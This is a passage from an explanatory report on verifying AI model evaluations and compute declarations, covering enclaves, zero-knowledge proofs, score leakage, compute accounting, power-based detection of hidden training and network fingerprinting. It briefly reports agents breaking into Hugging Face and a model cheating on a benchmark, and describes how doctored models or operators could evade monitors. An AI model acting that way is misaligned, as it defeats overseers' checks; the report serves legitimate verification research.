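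The experiments assume that the danger comes from outside, for example from a web page with hidden malicious instructions. The planning model and the agent are standard models from trusted public sources. With a frontier developer, an assessor may suspect the model itself. A misbehaving planner could write a harmful step into the plan, and the monitor would then approve it.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could contain agents like those that broke into Hugging Face by blocking network access and recording any attempt to gain it. That might well have worked, but it would also have prevented much of the test. KNOX blocks any departure from a plan set in advance, harmful or not, and an agent that has to find and exploit an unknown flaw can't list its steps beforehand. Letting the agents reach their package server would also have meant allowing some network calls, which the operating-system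 filters sort by type, not destination. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signed report doesn't directly show that KNOX installed those filters, and they leave fixing this to future work.

### Proving a score with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It needs no special hardware, so the assessor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or the owner of a data centre. To prove a test score, a developer would go through these steps:

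1. It publishes a fingerprint of its weights. (Cryptographers call this a commitment, and they usually mix in random data so that nobody can test a guess about the weights.)
2. It receives the questions and runs the model on them.
3. Software rewrites the whole calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with lookup tables for the functions that don't fit this form.
4. The developer commits to every intermediate result as well. A random challenge, which the developer can't choose, then picks a combination of the equations to check. If any step was false, the combination will almost certainly fail.
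5. Random masks hide the values that the check would otherwise reveal.
6. The assessor checks the proof using only the fingerprint, the questions and the score.

An assessor can use random numbers to check a calculation without repeating it. Take the multiplication of two tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. Multiplying *A* and *B* again takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. Instead, the assessor can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. For *n* = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*, as it does in these proofs, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, and *p* is often in the billions or far larger.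 Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind that don't require the assessor to see *A* or *B*.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to test results. Their system produces a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public test inputs. The developer needs to read the test questions to produce the proof, whereas an enclave can keep them hidden from the developer. The assessor can still prevent cheating by revealing the questions only after the developer has published the model's fingerprint, when it is too late to train that model on them, but this works only once for each set of questions.

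### How far the proofs are from frontier scale

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for auditing with these proofs. In their example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved model calculated a credit score from approved data, without revealing the model. On an Apple workstation, one proof for a model with 110 weights took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds, depending on the software. Without a proof, the model answers in about 5 millionths of a second, so proving took roughly 100,000 times as long. For image classifiers with up to 3.5 million weights, a proof took just under 8 seconds. Each proof covers only one answer, so proving the answers on a 1,000-image benchmark would take more than two hours.

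General-purpose software cannot handle much larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, one of the tools in that framework, could handle models that represent each token with up to 512 numbers before it ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine. Large language models use thousands, so they need proof systems designed for them. These systems have improved quickly. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM, an early system, took roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model.

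*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. Computing the same tokens without a proof was 41 to 50 times faster. Sable's proofs do not fully hide the weights, so for now they suit open models.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide them. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second.

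| System | Weights in the model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework | 110 to 3.5 million | One answer | 0.4 to 7.9 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | By default, the token that follows 1,024 others | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |

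The times are only a rough guide because the hardware differs from row to row. FlashProve could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each up to 1,024 tokens long, in about two and a half hours on a single GPU. Tests of that kind no longer look far from feasible at frontier scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, reports that the time for a 512-token check rose only from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as models grew from 0.125 billion to 13 billion weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

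The evaluations that matter most for safety are harder to prove. An agent might work through ten million tokens on one long task, and at FlashProve's speed the proof would take a GPU 25 hours. That estimate is too low, because a model's work on each new token grows with the amount of text before it, and FlashProve's figures are for only 1,024 tokens at a time. A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't cover the web browser, the command line or anything else the agent used.

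Proof systems also have a problem with arithmetic. Commercial services run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once. The proofs need exact whole numbers, so FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model. Sable's copy chooses a different next token from the original in 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's copy does so in 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. On a standard knowledge test, Sable's original model scored 83.2% and the copy scored 81.8%. A developer could avoid the mismatch by offering customers the whole-number copy. Solberg built software for this that generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when serving 32 requests at once.

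Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to leave the commercial service as it is. Song, an independent researcher, proposes recording what the service computes and then proving that a random sample of the steps was correct to within normal rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the work is wrong and the proof covers *k* random pieces, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − *σ*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If half of the work is wrong, 20 samples will miss the errors about once in a million times. If 1% is wrong, 20 samples will catch an error only 18% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a developer that has substituted a cheaper model, but poor at exposing small changes. Song's default settings are designed to tolerate errors in just under half of the work.

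### How much does a score give away?

A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, and a message with *N* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits:

log<sub>2</sub> 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits

Stealing a frontier model by collecting its scores is not practical. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Even if an assessor learned ten new bits of the weights from every score, copying the model would take 800 billion scores, or about 25,000 years at one score a second.

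Many secrets are much smaller than a model, though. Whether a developer trained on a particular book is one bit. If a model had memorised somebody's ten-digit phone number, a dishonest assessor could write a test program that gets the model to output the number and reports it three digits at a time, as scores between 0 and 999. This would take four runs, and every published result would look like an ordinary score. The enclave hides the program from the developer, so the developer couldn't find the trick by reading it. In Schnabl's protocol the regulator agrees to the program beforehand, so the regulator would have to catch the trick.

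A developer could use the same channel against the assessor. The developer's model reads the secret questions inside the enclave, and a doctored model could answer so that the score encodes some of what it read. The answers to 1,000 questions with four options each amount to 2,000 bits, so learning them all would take at least 200 runs. Limiting each test to five runs, for example, would protect nearly all of them.

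Several results can also expose a secret together, even if each one is harmless by itself. For example, a system might search a developer's training data and return only the number of matches. An assessor asks how many patients at one clinic had a particular disease, and gets 12. The assessor then asks the same question but leaves out patients born on 3 May 1979, and gets 11. If the assessor knows a patient with that birth date and no other patient shares it, the two totals reveal that this patient had the disease.

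Reporting only "pass" or "fail" limits each result to one bit, but this protects little if the assessor can choose the pass mark. The assessor can then find the exact score in ten runs by halving the remaining range each time. It would be safer to fix the pass mark and the number of runs in advance and to log every run publicly, as Schnabl's protocol does with its attestations.

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limits, because the score is part of the statement they prove. They can also leak information about the weights. Sable's proofs reveal some values from inside the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would give away all the weights. On average, each proof would reveal as much information as 1.7 million weights, whereas a score reveals ten bits. FlashProve avoids this leak, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that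 is plenty for audits, but a service with ten million uses a day would reach the limit in less than two days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a check that takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but each proof gives the assessor some of the weights.

Even a missing proof can reveal something about the model. When the whole-number copy disagrees with the model that produced an answer, an honest developer can't prove that answer. Song points out that these failures depend on the model's hidden calculations. If one model failed in this way once in 1,000 requests and another twice, an outsider who sent 10,000 requests would expect about 10 failures from the first and 20 from the second, and could probably tell which model was running.

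### From the tested model to the model in use

An attestation or a proof can establish that a particular test gave a particular result on particular weights, but not that the test is valid. An enclave running SWE-bench Verified would have signed scores that counted some correct solutions as failures. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating because it could examine the model's work, whereas a sealed test would have returned only a score, with no sign of the cheating. The enclave could also release the agent's full transcripts, but they would reveal far more than ten bits of information.

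Such a test also cannot show whether people do their jobs, so assessors need interviews and records to check that. For example, no calculation on OpenAI's weights would have uncovered the warning that got lost in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Software errors can also undermine the result. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how flaws in Google's code let the security firm "prove" a better result than it had.

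A developer can also submit one model for testing and deploy another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test conditions than on the road. The last part of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol is designed to close this gap by having the developer also run its public service in an enclave. When the developer loads a model, the enclave computes the model's fingerprint, compares it with the one in the public log and stops if they differ. Users then receive an attestation with every answer that ties the answer to the model and its test score. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a perfect safety score could take the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the test was inadequate.

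Cryptography can do the same without an enclave. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the developer publishes a fingerprint once and attaches a proof to each answer. Proving every answer would take a great deal of computation for a busy service, so a regulator might ask for proofs of a random sample. As with Song's method, sampling would catch wholesale substitution much more reliably than an occasional switch.

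A tiny correction changes the fingerprint as completely as a new model does, so requiring a new audit for every new fingerprint would penalize developers for fixing problems. A regulator would have to decide which updates need a full test without help from the fingerprint. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the filters around a model or the developer's hidden instructions to it, both of which affect its safety. Song's design would commit the developer to the hidden instructions and the number format as well as the weights.

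It is still largely unclear how any of this would work in a real audit of a closed model, because Schnabl's, Duddu's and Solberg's experiments and Anthropic's test of FlashProve all used openly available models. Anthropic has also worked on secure hardware, in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but to protect its weights and its users' data. The same hardware could in principle give outsiders signed evidence of which model is running.

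Only the people who receive the model's answers would get this evidence. A customer who checked every attestation from a public service would learn nothing about a model that the developer runs on other machines for its own staff. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal models like this.

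## How would a regulator know that nothing was left undeclared?

A regulator has to know that the models on a developer's other machines exist before it can check them. It would normally require a declaration, which is a formal list of the developer's models, training runs and use of computing power. An assessor can test whether each entry is correct, but testing whether the declaration is complete is much harder because an omission leaves no entry to examine.

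An audit of a declared model, however thorough, gives no evidence about whether the developer is running a more dangerous model in another building, because the result would be the same either way. This is the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues describe. A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance of an undeclared model before the audit should still think so afterwards, unless honesty about one model counts as a sign of honesty in general.

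A declaration can also be incomplete without anyone lying. A company can't declare a use of its computers that it doesn't understand, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up on its package server.

### Four questions and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Organisations that own or use large computing clusters would declare both the clusters and the work they do on them, including weights, data, training code and records of how hard the chips worked. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. To protect secrets, developers would submit all this through technology such as the secure hardware described in the last section. The verifier then has four questions to answer:

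- **Accuracy:** did the developer really do the work it declared?
- **Compliance:** does that work follow the rules?
- **Hidden work:** are the declared clusters also doing something else on a large scale?
- **Hidden clusters:** does the developer have large clusters that it has not declared?

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs mostly help with accuracy and compliance, whereas completeness depends on detecting hidden work and hidden clusters. A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If a verifier has a 95% chance of noticing hidden work but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the developer will build a hidden cluster.

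The paper proposes six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions on its own if fully developed.

1. **Security features in the chips.** A chip could refuse to start without approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job and stop the owner from deleting any. This gives the most direct view of what a chip did. However, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, and many hardware flaws are impossible to fix after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
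2. **Network taps.** Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange, and the verifier compares the samples with the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.
3. **Analogue sensors.** Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions, while trusted computers re-run random parts of the declared work. The verifier checks whether the declared work accounts for everything the sensors recorded. This works with existing chips but may need a new sensor for each one, as well as secure clusters for the re-runs.
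4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees confidentially see some of what their employer declared and regularly meet the verifier in person, so that they have a chance to report an omission.
5. **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope and look for inconsistencies.
6. **National intelligence.** Governments use informants, intercepted communications and hacking. This doesn't require the other side's cooperation, but third parties can't easily check the findings.

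The whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are the closest to being ready because they need no new hardware, but it is unclear how well they would work. By the paper's estimate, a determined cheat could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research on them makes substantial progress. These judgements come from a literature review and 18 expert interviews rather than trials.

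### Inspectors, cameras and slow cables

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also conclude that most methods need years of research. They are more hopeful about verification without the technology that is still missing, because a verifier with enough physical access can often use simpler tools.

| Method | What it could establish | What it needs | How ready it is |
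|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | The declared chips are there and stay there | Entry to the data centre | Could start immediately |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | New chips or an added processor | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Re-running declared work | The work gives the results the developer claims | A cluster that both sides trust | Needs early development |
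| Limits on connections between groups of chips | The chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Physical access and small changes to existing equipment | Probably feasible without major new technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared work | A tamper-proof enclosure | One design could take less than two years to develop and test |

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would spare the chip's owner an inspection, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from another place.

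Limiting connections works because training moves much more data than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. If the slow connection carried 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, sharing adjustments to 400 billion weights with another group, at two bytes each, would take about 22 hours. Ordinary training needs an exchange like this at every step. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so the limit would have to get stricter over time.

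Inspectors can count the chips in a building without much new technology, but they need some way to account for the chips' time to establish what those chips did.

### An accounting example

In compute accounting, the verifier works out how much computation the chips could have done and subtracts the work that the developer has declared and proved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this to prove that it did not carry out a forbidden training run. If the verified work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres and includes no such run, they had no capacity left for one.

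Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. Over 90 days they reach 40% of that speed on average, a figure known as utilisation:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

If the declared work explains 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> is missing. The missing work could be failed jobs and small experiments that nobody listed, but it could also be a training run at five times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. To exclude a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup>, the verifier must be accurate to:

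10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ≈ 3%

Such a run would need about 3,200 of the 100,000 chips for the whole period, or all of them for just under three days.

A regulator can confirm the number of chips and days fairly easily, but not the utilisation. Each percentage point of utilisation here represents 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a developer that reports 40% when the chips reached 41.3% leaves 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP out of its accounts, which is enough to hide the run.

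Repeated calculations cause another problem. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. If they do this throughout, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of the usual six, which is a third more work for the same model. If all the declared work in the example is training, counted at six operations per parameter and token, the developer could explain the entire gap by claiming that it repeated calculations for about 60% of that work.

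Re-running samples of the declared work on identical chips would help with both problems, because it would show how long the work should take. If a job needs 60 days at its normal speed and the developer says it took 70, the verifier can ask what the chips were doing for the other ten. The developer might have a good explanation, such as broken equipment, and would presumably have repair records to support it.

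### What power use can reveal

Every operation uses energy, but a regulator would find it hard to convert electricity use into an independent total of operations because the energy per operation varies a great deal. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100 chips. Within a single 16-bit number format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

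A cheat can therefore run its declared work on cheap numbers, let the verifier assume expensive ones, and use the energy it saves for hidden work:

hidden work ≤ [declared work × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) + spare overhead energy] ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the lowest energy use of a hidden one. With the 16-bit figures, each declared operation can free up 1.09 picojoules, enough for two hidden operations at the minimum of 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

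Kimpson and colleagues express the amount of work that could be hidden as a share of the chip's peak capacity in the declared number format. If the verifier has only a power meter and confirmation of that format, it can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the peak. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This bound is pessimistic, partly because its lowest-energy operations multiply zeros, which doesn't train a model. But they also constructed cheating runs that used the same energy as honest ones and hid work equal to as much as 0.41 of the peak.

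The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed and data movement and can re-run the declared work. The verifier must also assume that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two realistic AI workloads, and that the chip was never cold. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed without trusting the operator. The 100,000 chips in the example have a peak capacity of 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over the 90 days, so even a bound of 0.059 would allow up to 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of undeclared work, more than four times the run that the regulator wants to exclude. This comparison is rough, because the measurements come from single chips and no formula yet exists for a whole data centre. Still, total power use appears far too imprecise for accounting to within 3%.

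The pattern of power use may be more informative than the total. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as its speed changes. The method needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator had declared only inference (running finished models for users), it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

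Of eight ways to disguise the training, the only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each step. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. At those rates, a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> would grow to about 2 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 6% to 12% of the total in the accounting example, making it easier to notice. So far, all the evidence about detection comes from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm.

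Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on an Nvidia H200 chip running a small model. He recorded the electric current during permitted work and built a monitor that reports anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise roughly 270,000 false alarms a day, so a regulator would need to combine alarms before acting on them.

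The operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected hidden training that shared the chip with inference. It still recognised ordinary training and raised no extra alarms, so an obvious test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

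These patterns are most useful in a data centre whose operator has promised not to train models at all. Where a developer openly trains one model, a rhythm that indicates training does not show whether the developer is also training another.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden run is of little use to a developer that can't get the results out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. It would work like this:

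1. The device computes a fingerprint of all the data that passes through and sends the regulator only the fingerprints.
2. The developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the regulator picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility confirms that the data match the fingerprints. It then repeats the declared work to see whether it produces the recorded output.

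If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how much data the cluster handles.

The developer might worry that such a device could send the developer's secrets to the regulator, and the regulator might worry that the developer has tampered with it. In this design neither has to trust the other's processors, because simple optical splitters copy the light in the fibre and let each side watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to change it. If the regulator's processor sent anything except the correct fingerprints, the developer would see it.

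Ordinary network traffic can also hide messages. Each packet of data includes some arbitrary numbers, and a developer could choose these to encode a message. The device replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so the result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.

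The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. When a facility repeats a model's work, tiny rounding differences can lead to different words, so the checker has to tolerate some variation, and a developer could hide data in it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect that making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this leak, and some developers have made progress on doing so.

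Internal deployment would usually leave a trace. If a developer's staff used an undeclared model from their offices, their requests and its answers would pass through the device. Agents that did all their work inside the cluster would send much less through the device, perhaps only a short final report.

The device exists only as a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans network traffic at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Even a perfect device would cover only the connections it sits on, so inspectors would still have to look for other cables, radio links and sites.

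### Chip records and people

A regulator can start looking for undeclared sites by comparing chipmakers' sales with what buyers have declared, since few companies make advanced AI chips. It can then ask to see a random sample of the registered chips. If 3,200 of 100,000 registered chips are missing, a sample of 93 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, with inspections and perhaps cameras. Chips sold before such a scheme began would be harder to trace, and a chip at its declared site can still be used for undeclared work.

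People who work on a hidden project could report it, which gives the regulator a separate source of evidence. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. A hidden project would try to use far fewer, but it would still need people to run the chips, prepare the data and keep the records consistent. If 50 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people, it is 18%. These figures are only illustrative because colleagues influence each other, but they show why whistleblowing would be less effective if AI replaced engineers.

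The dismissals at OpenAI are a reminder that much also depends on whether employees feel safe, which is partly a question of legal protection.

Interviews and whistleblowers can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because a developer that corrupts a power recording or reroutes a cable needs somebody to do it, and that person could tell the regulator. Evidence is strongest when it comes from sources the developer would have to falsify separately, such as the chip maker's sales records, the electricity company's meter and staff testimony. A job log and a utilisation report from the same database are much closer to a single source.

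### Three objections

**Developers can spread computing over many sites.** The hidden run in the example needs about 3,200 chips for 90 days, and a developer could place 320 at each of ten sites, so that each looks too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and they think a treaty may have to cover even fairly small sites. A declaration could also add up all the chips under one company's control, wherever they are. If training ever works well on thousands of ordinary home computers, chip records won't help much, although such a project would probably involve many people who could report it.

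**More efficient training makes dangerous runs smaller.** Bucknall and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years. To rule out such a run on the same cluster, the accounts would have to be accurate to 0.4% instead of 3%. Better chips and larger clusters increase the accuracy required even further.

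*Verifying International Agreements on AI* largely concedes this point, arguing that verification probably can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely but can let governments see the newest capabilities early and prepare defences before they spread. This aim is much more modest than permanent prevention, and it seems realistic. It means that a threshold for accounting has to move with the frontier, while a rule against one specific dangerous capability will become harder to verify every year.

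A data centre's other customers have a right to privacy. A cloud company may rent the same building to a hospital, a bank and an AI developer, and a regulator who wants to account for every chip needs some information about all of these customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that secure hardware could issue receipts for computing work. A company that runs weather simulations could then combine a month's receipts into a single statement that its chips did no AI work, without revealing the simulations.

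Other methods are less private than they look. Researchers have worked out the architecture of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a sensor can be intrusive even if it never reads any data. The fingerprinting device reveals no customer data to the regulator during normal operation, but the developer has to store the data for as long as the agreement requires, which could conflict with a promise to delete customers' conversations.

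Exempting small customers would protect many of them with little downside, but a developer could stay below the limit by renting 100 chips through each of 32 shell companies. The cloud company could look for this by checking who pays and whether supposedly unrelated customers' machines exchange large amounts of data. Neither check requires reading the data.

### Domestic rules and treaties between rivals

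Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government with a large budget, skilled hackers and control over local companies. A domestic regulator can use simpler methods because it usually faces a company whose suppliers, bank and electricity provider are all subject to the same law.

| Method | Under domestic regulation | In a treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records and inspections | Suitable now, since the regulator can compare buyers' and sellers' records | Suitable, but inspectors must allow for a government that falsifies both |
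| Chips' own usage counters and certificates | Useful if the regulator trusts the chip maker | Weak until both sides can check the chips' design and manufacture |
| Power meters | A cheap extra check, best where training is forbidden | The same, with stronger protection against tampering |
| Network taps and jointly secured clusters | Probably excessive for most companies | Worth developing, because they require little trust |
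| Interviews and whistleblowers | Suitable now | Useful, but a government can threaten its own citizens |
| National intelligence | Hard to justify as routine supervision of companies | States already do it, and it needs no permission |

Whether the regulator trusts the chip maker makes the biggest practical difference. If it accepts the chips' own counters, it has little need for power meters to estimate how much work the chips did, and it could do the accounting from records that most data centres probably keep already. It would still need to confirm that the counters cover every chip, including rented ones.

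Domestic law is hardest to enforce abroad. A developer can rent 3,200 chips in another country, where its home regulator can't send inspectors without permission. The regulator can require the developer to declare that capacity and can ask for the rental contracts, but it would need help from the other country's government or the cloud company that owns the chips to check what they did.

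## Do the rules bind public and private research alike?

Declarations can give a complete account only of the organisations required to make them. If a law leaves out universities or the armed forces, a regulator can account for every chip in every company and still know nothing about an equally capable model in a government laboratory.

Public research here means work at universities, government laboratories and the armed forces, whether or not anyone publishes it. Private research means work at companies, including the large part that stays in-house. (Private universities such as Stanford belong with the public ones for this purpose, because exemptions for academic research usually treat them alike.)

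Public and private research often overlap. The US government owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private contractor runs it. Companies train and adapt models under defence contracts, and professors start companies while keeping their posts. In New York, state money and private donations fund the Empire AI consortium's computing cluster, which researchers from several universities share. A law that sorts research by type of organisation has to classify each of these arrangements, and some organisations can change type by filing legal paperwork.

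### One training run, four owners

Suppose someone trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice the threshold in California and New York. On the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, the run would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost roughly $225 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour.

A model with the same weights could belong to a company that sells it, a company that only lets its own staff use it, a consortium of universities or a defence ministry. The table assumes that each owner does some of its work where the laws apply, that the selling company has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that the ministry is European for the EU's law and American for the state laws.

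| Owner | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company that sells the model** | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report at release, report incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same, plus a filed disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
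| **Company that only uses it internally** | Unsettled; probably the same duties if the use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU | As above but with no release report; below $500 million in revenue, no framework or summaries either | As in California, with the same revenue test |
| **University consortium** | None while the model serves only scientific research | No exemption; duties depend on revenue | None for New York universities doing academic research, or for Empire AI; other consortia may have duties |
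| **Defence ministry** | None if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security use | Almost certainly none | None |

The state columns are based on the text of the two laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

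### Internal use and science under the EU's Act

The selling company must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model reaches the threshold or the company expects it to, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The company's duty to assess and reduce risks then covers the model's whole life, including development before release.

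It is much less clear whether the Act applies if the company never releases the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question and works through the arguments. The answer depends largely on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the other software people need to use it. The Act applies to a system once its developer puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the same article of the Act mentions only placing them on the market.

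Pistillo, of Apollo Research, avoids this obstacle by relying on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff can't do much with a model that isn't built into a system, so nearly every model in internal use would qualify. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones.

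The best argument against Pistillo is a sentence in the same recital that he quotes only in a footnote. According to that sentence, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the same distinction. The Act therefore probably covers a company that runs a paid service on its internal model. A company that uses the model only to design its successor could argue that no customer depends on it, although designing successors is one of the internal uses that researchers worry about most.

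The Act's exclusion for science is open to public and private researchers alike. It covers only models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a university's system could fail to qualify. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but its preamble distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which gets no such exclusion once a model or system is deployed.

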